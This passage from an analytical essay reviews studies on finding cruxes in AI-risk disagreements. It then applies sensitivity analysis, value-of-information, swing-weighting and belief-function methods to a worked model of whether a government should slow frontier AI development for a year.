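In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

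0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If they didn't, the participant would already have a reason to revise the 25%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare such questions with asking an oracle who knows whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. One way to make the comparison is with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

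H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

At 25%, the participant's uncertainty is 0.811 bits, all of which the oracle would remove. Learning whether the event happened would leave 0.335 bits in one case and 0.878 in the other, or 0.769 on average, so the answer would remove about 5% of the uncertainty. In the matching example, a skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened, or to 0.41% if it didn't. The average change is less than one percentage point, but it removes about 9% of the skeptic's uncertainty, which is much smaller to begin with.

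These results agree with what Rosenberg and colleagues found in practice, where at least half the participants in each group had a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. The gap also persists in the example, since the skeptic's estimate after the worst news (3.37%) is still lower than the concerned participant's after the best news (6.2%).

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people, on average. For the best shared crux, the METR question, the typical pair was 22.7 points apart and expected to be 21.48 points apart after learning the answer, so the answer would close about 5% of the gap.

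Such questions are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Suppose two people agree on how likely an event is. Each person's possible future estimates must average out to that person's present one, so the differences between the two people's estimates must also average out to the present difference. Learning whether the event happens can therefore bring them closer, on average, only if they disagree about how likely it is.

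Suppose a concerned person at 25% thinks METR has a 60% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, and would move to 30% if it did and 17.5% if it didn't. A skeptic at 1% gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them starts at 24 points, and would grow to 24.5 if METR found the abilities or shrink to 17 if it didn't. An observer who puts the chance of the finding at 35%, midway between the two, would expect a gap of 19.6 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR doesn't find the abilities and the concerned person has predicted badly.

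The most useful questions are those on which the two sides make different predictions about the next few years. The participants found few of these. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

### Finding better questions

Another Forecasting Research Institute project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to produce better forecasting questions by asking people what would change their minds. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

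The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the 10. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was 11, but there were so few forecasters that the difference could be due to chance.

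The table shows the five best questions of each kind, with the share of the maximum possible information that each would provide.

| Rank | From the interviews | From forecasting platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (6.34%) | A project to align superintelligence succeeds (0.28%) |
| 2 | AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement (3.55%) | A long-running bet on the Turing test (0.27%) |
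| 3 | Revenue from deep learning (1.68%) | Brain emulation (0.23%) |
| 4 | Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI (1.59%) | Machines match human intelligence (0.14%) |
| 5 | Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible (1.37%) | Restrictions on computing power (0.13%) |

Nine times a very small amount is still small, and even the best question, about an event that would itself be a disaster, would provide only about 6% of what an oracle could. The eight forecasters were also relatively skeptical, and skeptics may learn most from concrete harm. The experts in the study put more value on questions about whether AI systems were aligned.

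The question about restrictions on computing power is the only one in the table about slowing AI, and it scored lowest. The score, value of information, measures how much a piece of news would change someone's estimate of the risk, not how much a policy would change the risk itself. The question could have scored low because restrictions are unlikely, because they would make little difference, or because people expect governments to impose them only after something has already gone wrong. The low score therefore doesn't show that the forecasters thought restrictions would be useless.

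### Whether the disagreement is about facts or values

Research can help settle disagreements about how AI works, but people who disagree about what matters will have to bargain. In *Why They Disagree*, a study of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) try to tell which kind of disagreement divides the guests. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises. For each pair of guests with opposing conclusions, they then used the models to look for premises that couldn't both be true, and to separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was settled.

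The table gives the main results for existential risk and jobs. The first column of figures shows how often each kind of premise came up in the arguments about existential risk. If all premises were equally contentious, each kind would cause disagreement about that often.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, jobs |
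|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only about a ninth concerned values. Guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but these made up a much smaller share of their disagreements than of their discussion. By contrast, values made up about a third of the dispute over AI companionship, because guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person.

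The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute largely to whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. A slowdown is an attempt to make that growth gradual enough, so someone could agree with LeCun that gradual progress is safe and still support a slowdown.

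The study's obvious weakness is that people often leave their values unstated. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values, and may have missed others. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but this review tested whether the models understood each guest, not whether they correctly identified what two guests disagreed about. The guests also aren't typical of the public. Still, the adversarial collaboration gave participants months to bring out any hidden conflict of values, and it too found that they disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about how AI would behave.

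### Asking a language model for the crux

Asking a language model which questions a decision depends on would be much cheaper. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They had models make many separate forecasts of the same event, and counted a question as a crux if the forecasts gave different answers to it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They compared these cruxes with the ones a model had named in advance. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

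For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model's listed cruxes included whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To check whether the two lists matched, the researchers pooled all the cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again. The real lists overlapped less than the shuffled ones, so the model had missed some of its cruxes and systematically named different ones.

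On Metaculus, this could be partly because the model named its cruxes before searching the web for news to use in its forecasts. That can't explain the basketball result, because there the model had already read all the scouting reports used in its forecasts.

The test used basketball forecasts, and the result might be different for AI policy. But it is a good reason not to ask a chatbot once for the cruxes of the debate over AI speed and treat its answer as a finding. It would be better to have the model argue the question many times and compare the arguments. Many runs are needed because new cruxes kept appearing across nine forecasts of a single game, and any five of those forecasts contained, on average, only 61% of the total. Even then, the comparison would show only where the model's own reasoning varies, which may not be where people disagree.

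People may be no better than models at predicting what would change their minds. Participants in both Forecasting Research Institute projects had to make such predictions, and nobody will know how well they did until the events happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking as questions resolve in 2030, but the incidents of 2026 allow an earlier check. Researchers could ask the skeptics from 2023 whether the attack on Hugging Face is the kind of demonstration they had in mind, and whether they have raised their estimates by as much as they said they would.

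### Disagreement about risk and disagreement about speed

These attempts to find cruxes all concern how dangerous AI is or other questions that forecasters can score, not how fast AI should advance. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both were far too high. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger of misalignment seriously but disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last.

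Two people could agree that the risk of extinction is 20% and still disagree about a year's delay, because one thinks it would reduce the risk to 18% and the other to 19.9%. On a simple count of living people, the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so the first person should accept it and the second should refuse it. Rosenberg and colleagues' method would record no disagreement between them.

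Values could also matter more in a debate about speed than they did on the podcast. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so discussing its likelihood seldom exposes a conflict of values. Such conflicts emerge when people discuss speed, because they have to weigh extinction against the deaths of people who are ill now, or against life under a rival's AI. In the timing models, counting individual deaths rather than only the end of humanity was enough to move the best launch date by decades.

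An adversarial collaboration about speed would therefore need different participants and different questions. It could ask people who want to accelerate, people who want to race China, and people who want to pace or pause to assess one specific proposal, such as a 12-month limit on American capability research. Each participant would estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the limit, the chance that China would take the lead, and the number of deaths the delay would cause. They would also judge how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with extinction. The organizers could then swap one answer at a time between two participants to see which swap reverses a recommendation. This differs from asking which news would most change an estimate of the risk.

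## Tests of whether one consideration dominates

Even after estimating the risk of catastrophe, the effect of a slowdown and the chance that a rival takes the lead, experts on both sides may not know whether any one of these settles the decision. Engineers and health economists face the same problem when choosing between flood defenses or medical treatments, and they have developed several tests for it. A formula with six inputs can show how these tests work and where they can mislead.

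### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow frontier AI development for one year. To compare the consequences, it expresses all of them in percentage points of catastrophe risk, so that a loss of 2 points is as bad as a 2% chance of catastrophe. The value of slowing down is then

p × r + u − b − l × d.

The table explains the inputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Meaning | Central value | Range |
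|---|---|---|---|
| p | Risk of catastrophe without the slowdown | 20% | 2% to 60% |
| r | Share of that risk the slowdown removes | 25% | 5% to 60% |
| u | Misuse the slowdown prevents | 1 point | 0 to 3 |
| b | Benefits lost through the delay | 2 points | 0 to 2.5 |
| l | Chance that a rival overtakes because of the slowdown | 20% | 0% to 60% |
| d | Harm if it does, compared with a catastrophe | 15% | 5% to 50% |

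At the central values, the slowdown gains 5 points by removing a quarter of a 20% risk and 1 point by preventing misuse. It loses 2 points from delayed benefits and 3 points from the expected harm of a rival's lead (20% of 15). The net gain is 1 point, which narrowly favors the government slowing down.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input across its range while the others stay at their central values.

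| Input | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −3.5 | +11 | 16% |
| r | −3 | +8 | 20% |
| l | +4 | −5 | 27% |
| d | +3 | −6 | 20% |
| b | +3 | +0.5 | 3 points |
| u | 0 | +3 | 0 points |

Changing p, r, l or d alone can reverse the decision, but changing b or u alone can at most produce a tie, which happens if the slowdown prevents no misuse.

No single consideration dominates at the central values. Raising l reverses the decision while misalignment, misuse and benefits stay the same, so none of those three settles it. Lowering p also reverses it while competition stays the same, so competition doesn't settle it either.

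The break-even values in published models are results of this kind. For example, Roussel and colleagues calculate how severe a catastrophe must be before a state should pause, holding the risk from racing at 15%. Gan doubled the assumed period of rapid progress from 18 to 36 months, and all but one of the main comparisons kept the same direction.

A single reversal disproves dominance, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. For example, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years, that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive now count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Jones then changes the inputs one at a time, and the best level of spending never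 falls below 5% of GDP. It is 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, and 5.9% if money could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the inputs varied together, and the best spending was zero in 33.1% of them. This is partly because the simulations allowed lower values than the single changes did, but combining the two single changes above is also enough to bring the best spending to zero. If the risk is 0.5% and money could remove at most a fifth of it, Jones's formula implies that the first dollar buys only about 85 cents' worth of safety. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, so the case for spending is still fairly strong, but much weaker than it would seem from the single changes alone.

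### Changing inputs together

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to explain the problem. If each input's range is one side of a cube, moving one input at a time from the center never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, 8% with the six in the worked example, and 0.25% with ten.

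Changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever values the others take. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third relied on this method, though fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear.

The worked example multiplies p by r and l by d, so it isn't linear. If r is zero, p has no effect on the total, because a slowdown removes none of the risk whether that risk is 2% or 60%. If r is 60%, moving p across that range changes the total by almost 35 points.

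When all six inputs can take extreme values together, the total runs from −32.4 to +39, compared with −6 to +11 when only one input changes. Misalignment does dominate in a small share of these combinations. The other considerations can count against slowing down by at most 32.5 points, and misalignment outweighs that if p is 60% and r is above about 54%, so slowing down is then right whatever the other inputs are. Competition cannot dominate in this way, because it counts for at most 30 points against slowing down, while the other considerations could contribute 39 in favor.

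Variance-based sensitivity analysis covers the full range of input combinations. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, calculates the total for many random combinations, and finds the variance of the totals, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol devised, then divide this variance among the inputs.

An input's first-order index is the expected share of the variance that would disappear if somebody fixed that input, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains. If V is the total, the first-order index of p is

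Var(E[V | p]) / Var(V),

where E[V | p] is the average total for a given value of p. The total index of p is the expected share of the variance that would remain if somebody fixed every input except p. Unlike the first-order index, it includes the effects p has in combination with other inputs.

If the inputs in the example are independent and each is equally likely to take any value in its range, the indices are as follows.

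| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| p | 28% | 35% |
| r | 23% | 30% |
| l | 22% | 26% |
| d | 14% | 19% |
| u | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| b | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If an input's two indices differ, the input interacts with others. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two are equal only if the input's effect simply adds to that of the others, as it does for u and b. Analysts can also calculate an index for a group of inputs. Here misalignment (p and r together) accounts for 58% of the variance and competition (l and d together) for 41%.

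The total index is especially useful when people disagree about whether a slowdown would raise or lower the risk. Suppose r could be anywhere from −30% to +30%. When r is at its central value of zero, changing p has no effect, so the one-at-a-time test would make the risk of catastrophe look irrelevant. The first-order index of p is also zero, because the effects of p when r is positive cancel out its effects when r is negative. But the total index of p is about 10%, which shows that p matters once r is known.

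These calculations assume that the inputs are independent, and that assumption can change the answer. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and r is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, which keeps the averages at 20% and 25%. If the two are unrelated, p × r averages 5 points. But AI may be most dangerous when alignment is hard and safety research therefore achieves little. If r is always 5% when p is 35%, and 45% when p is 5%, p × r averages only 2 points. The total then falls from +1 to −2, and the government should not slow down, even though neither average has changed.

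A large Sobol index also doesn't mean that an input could change the decision. If every total in the example were 33 points higher, slowing down would be right whatever the inputs were. The indices would be the same, because adding a constant doesn't affect the variance.

### The value of finding out

In a choice between two options, uncertainty about an input matters only if learning its true value could change the choice. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Switzerland's search for a place to bury nuclear waste. Geologists compared three sites, partly by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. One uncertain factor might change that chance a lot without changing which site was best, while another with a smaller effect might change the choice. Further research should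 concentrate on the second factor.

The expected value of perfect information about an input is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the government learned the input's true value before choosing. Suppose r is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. Without knowing which, the government slows down and gets +1 on average. If it learned that r was 5%, slowing down would give −3, so it would carry on and get 0. If it learned that r was 45%, it would slow down and get +5. The average with the information is 2.5, so the information is worth 1.5 points.

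| Input | Two equally likely values | Totals | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 5% or 45% | −3 or +5 | 1.5 points |
| p | 5% or 35% | −2.75 or +4.75 | 1.375 points |
| l | 0% or 40% | +4 or −2 | 1 point |
| u | 0 or 2 points | 0 or +2 | nothing |

Learning any one of r, p or l has a 50% chance of changing the decision, so the difference in value comes from how bad the mistake would have been. Learning u is worth nothing because the government would not do better by carrying on, whatever u turned out to be.

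The value of information, unlike a Sobol index, has a unit that a policymaker can use. Knowing r would be as good as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points without giving anything up, so the government should sacrifice no more than that reduction is worth to learn r. Health economists have long used the method to compare policies, according to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*.

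Real studies provide imperfect information, which is worth less. A trial of safety research that could distinguish an r of 5% from an r of 45%, but was right only 80% of the time, would be worth 0.7 points, less than half the value of certainty. A trial that was right less than 62.5% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government should slow down regardless of the result.

Straub and colleagues point out that the values of separate inputs don't add up. Learning r is worth 1.5 points and learning l is worth 1, but learning both is worth only 1.5. Once the government knows r, finding out whether a rival would overtake can no longer improve the decision. Conversely, knowing u is worthless by itself but adds a little value if the government already knows p, r and l.

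These values also depend on how close the decision was. If slowing down prevented 5 points of misuse instead of 1, the total would be positive even with r at 5%, and learning r would be worth nothing, although r would still be one of the largest sources of variance.

### Weighing values with swing weights

The first three tests assume that everyone agrees how bad each outcome is. But b and d are partly value judgments, which more data can't settle.

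Multi-criteria analysis is a family of methods for making choices when several aims have no common unit. In one of these methods, swing weighting, people judge how much specific changes matter instead of how important something is in general. In the worked example, each person would first see how the two options differ on each consideration. One such difference, or swing, is that slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The person would then give 100 points to the swing they think matters most and score the others relative to it.

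The table shows invented answers from three people who agree on every fact. The first has the values built into the central estimates.

| Swing | First person | Prioritizes AI's benefits | Fears a rival's victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 15% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Some misuse prevented | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| A year of AI's benefits lost | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of a rival overtaking rises from 0% to 20% | 60 | 60 | 100 |
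| Balance for slowing down | +20 | −40 | −60 |

The first person should slow down and the other two should carry on, because the second puts b at 5 points instead of 2 and the third puts d at 50% instead of 15%. They could argue for months about the probability of catastrophe without discovering that these differences explain their disagreement.

Each weight must reflect the size of the swing. The government isn't choosing between extinction and medicine, even though almost everyone would say that avoiding extinction is more important than getting medicines a year earlier. If the slowdown only cut the risk from 20% to 19%, the first person's 100 points should fall to 20, and the balance would become −60. People with a general sense that extinction matters most may forget to make this adjustment. Polls on the importance of human control of AI can't supply swing weights either, because their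 questions don't specify how much control a policy would gain.

An interviewer can check the weights by asking for the smallest cut in the risk that would justify losing a year of benefits. The first person gave 100 points to a cut of five percentage points and 40 to a year of benefits, so the answer should be two percentage points. If the person says ten, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Swing weighting fails for people who refuse to make such trades. Someone who considers any avoidable chance of extinction unacceptable would give the catastrophe swing an unlimited weight, and that consideration would dominate by definition. The interviewer could test this by asking whether the person would accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer. Anyone who says yes is giving the swing a finite weight, though perhaps a very large one.

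### When nobody knows the probabilities

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability is a poor way to describe the risk of an AI catastrophe. Probability works well for randomness, he says, but most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, not the 1/3 you might estimate from the proportion of stars you have seen. Stars could also be on all three unseen sides, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it, and the difference between them is ignorance.

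Experts could describe the risk of catastrophe in the same way, by dividing 100% between certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. By Lohn's formula, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 20%, 80% and 0% therefore gives the same probability, 20%, as one who answers 5%, 20% and 75%. In the worked example, the first expert's answers give a total of +1. The second expert has a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 80%, so the total could be anything from −2.75 to +16. If the probability is 20%, slowing down is the right choice across the whole range only if ignorance is 20% or less.

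The distinction also affects how to combine experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% confident. The table also shows what their combined estimate would imply for the worked example.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility | Total for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% | +4 to +21 |
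| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% | −2.9 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% | −3.3 to +4 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% | +0.3 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence, so agreement between the experts strengthens a conclusion. If the experts contradict each other, Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the remaining belief. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently, so the result falls between their answers. The same two statements, 15% and 20%, can therefore support slowing down or carrying on, depending on what the experts meant and whether their evidence overlaps. Most experts on AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so pooling is usually the better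 choice.

Lohn applies the idea to the concerned and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose initial estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have had a belief of only 0.05%, in which case they would have agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed about the evidence against one. Lohn doubts this happened, because the skeptics' argument that the world changes slowly counts as evidence against a catastrophe, while the concerned group's argument about species dying out counts as evidence for one. But nobody asked the participants to separate the two kinds of evidence.

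Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Their answers would still be guesses about something nobody can measure, and experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities. He also warns that combining conflicting evidence can produce strange results, and that belief and plausibility are then not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

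If the government has no probabilities, it needs a rule for choosing between whole ranges of outcomes. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018), one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Neither slowing down nor carrying on dominates in the worked example, and Denœux describes five rules for such cases. The table applies these rules to the full ranges. It scores a world without a catastrophe as 0, so carrying on scores minus p.

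| Rule | What it compares | Carry on | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst outcome | −60 | −89.5 | Carry on |
| Maximax | Best outcome | −2 | +2.2 | Slow down |
| Hurwicz | Midpoint of worst and best | −31 | −43.7 | Carry on |
| Laplace | Average outcome | −31 | −28.9 | Slow down |
| Minimax regret | Largest possible regret | 39 | 32.4 | Slow down |

Maximin, the most pessimistic rule, picks the option with the least bad worst case. It favors carrying on, because in the worst case for slowing down, the slowdown hardly reduces a 60% risk of catastrophe and a hostile rival also gets ahead. Minimax regret picks the option that could turn out least badly compared with the alternative. It favors slowing down, because the largest possible mistake is to carry on when a slowdown would have removed most of a large risk. Two people who both appeal to caution can therefore reach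 opposite conclusions if one tries to avoid the worst outcome and the other tries to avoid the worst mistake.

Denœux finds problems with some of these rules. Laplace's rule treats every state as equally likely, so splitting one state into two can change the answer. In his example, an investor's best choice under the rule changes when he splits one economic scenario into two, one with life on Mars and one without. Minimax regret can change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available, so adding a permanent ban as an option could affect the choice between a one-year slowdown and carrying on.

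### What the tests take for granted

All five tests start from the same formula, so none of them can detect a consideration that the formula omits. For example, the worked example leaves out concentration of power. If giving a regulator control over AI companies did 2 points of harm, the total would fall from +1 to −1.

The formula could also combine its terms wrongly. It counts the harm of a rival's lead in full even when a catastrophe happens, in which case the lead would make little difference. Counting that harm only in the 85% of cases without a catastrophe raises the total from 1 to 1.45. But a rival that took the lead might take less care, which would raise the risk of catastrophe and lower the total again.

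The choice of ranges matters just as much. The benefits of AI account for only 0.5% of the variance because b stops at 2.5 points, roughly the share of people who die each year in Bostrom's timing models. If b could go as high as 20, as an accelerationist might say, it would account for about 24%, and changing b alone would be enough to reverse the decision. Saltelli and colleagues describe the temptation to narrow ranges until a result looks firm, and recommend checking whether analysts have done so. People can also widen a consideration's range to make it look important.

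Economists had a similar dispute over the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report that argued for early and strong action on climate change. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) describes a critique that faulted both the review's authors and their opponents for using very uncertain numbers without a rigorous sensitivity analysis. Each side could show that its own assumptions supported its conclusion, but this did not show how much of the full range of assumptions supported it.

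The value of information has a related limit. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* notes that this measure covers only the uncertainty the analyst has described. In the worked example, the most valuable input to learn is r, which nobody has measured. Its possible values of 5% and 45% are guesses, so the 1.5-point value of learning it is also a guess. If the possible values were 20% and 30%, learning r would be worth nothing, because slowing down would never be worse than carrying on.

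### A study with experts from both sides

The adversarial collaboration on a 12-month limit could run all of these tests, with perhaps ten accelerationists, ten racers and ten supporters of pacing or a pause. Before anyone gave a number, each group would add any considerations it thought the formula lacked. The organizers would keep them all, and participants could set any they thought irrelevant to zero.

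Each participant would then give a central estimate and a range for every input. The organizers would use the lowest and highest values that any participant considered plausible, so that nobody could narrow the ranges to get a particular result. They would ask for r twice, once supposing that AI is very dangerous and once supposing that it isn't, because the worked example shows how much the link between p and r can matter. They would also ask Lohn's two questions about the evidence for and against a catastrophe. Participants would give their swing weights privately, before seeing what their estimates implied.

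To test each consideration, the organizers would fix it at its central value and search the ranges of the others for a combination that reversed the decision. With ranges this wide, they would almost certainly find one, so they should also report how far the other inputs had to move. A consideration would come close to dominating if only an extreme combination of the others could outweigh it.

Sobol indices could then show how much of the disagreement comes from values. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recommends treating the choice of scenario as one more variable in a single analysis, instead of reporting each scenario separately. Each simulation could likewise combine one randomly chosen participant's factual estimates with another's swing weights. If the choice of swing weights had a larger index than the choice of factual estimates, more research on AI risk would do little to bring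 the groups together.

The organizers should calculate the value of information separately for each participant, because people with different values need different facts. The table shows this calculation for the three people in the swing-weighting example, using the same pairs of equally likely values as before.

| What they could learn | First person | Prioritizes AI's benefits | Fears a rival's victory |
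|---|---|---|---|
| r, the share of risk removed | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| p, the risk of catastrophe | 1.375 | 0.875 | 0 |
| l, the chance of being overtaken | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

For the first two people, the best use of research money is to measure how much a slowdown improves safety. The person who fears a rival's victory would carry on even if r were 45% or p were 35%, so learning either value wouldn't change that person's decision. Only learning the chance of being overtaken would be useful to all three, and it also has the highest combined value. On these numbers, a study meant to persuade all three groups should begin by testing whether Chinese progress slows when American companies withhold their newest models.
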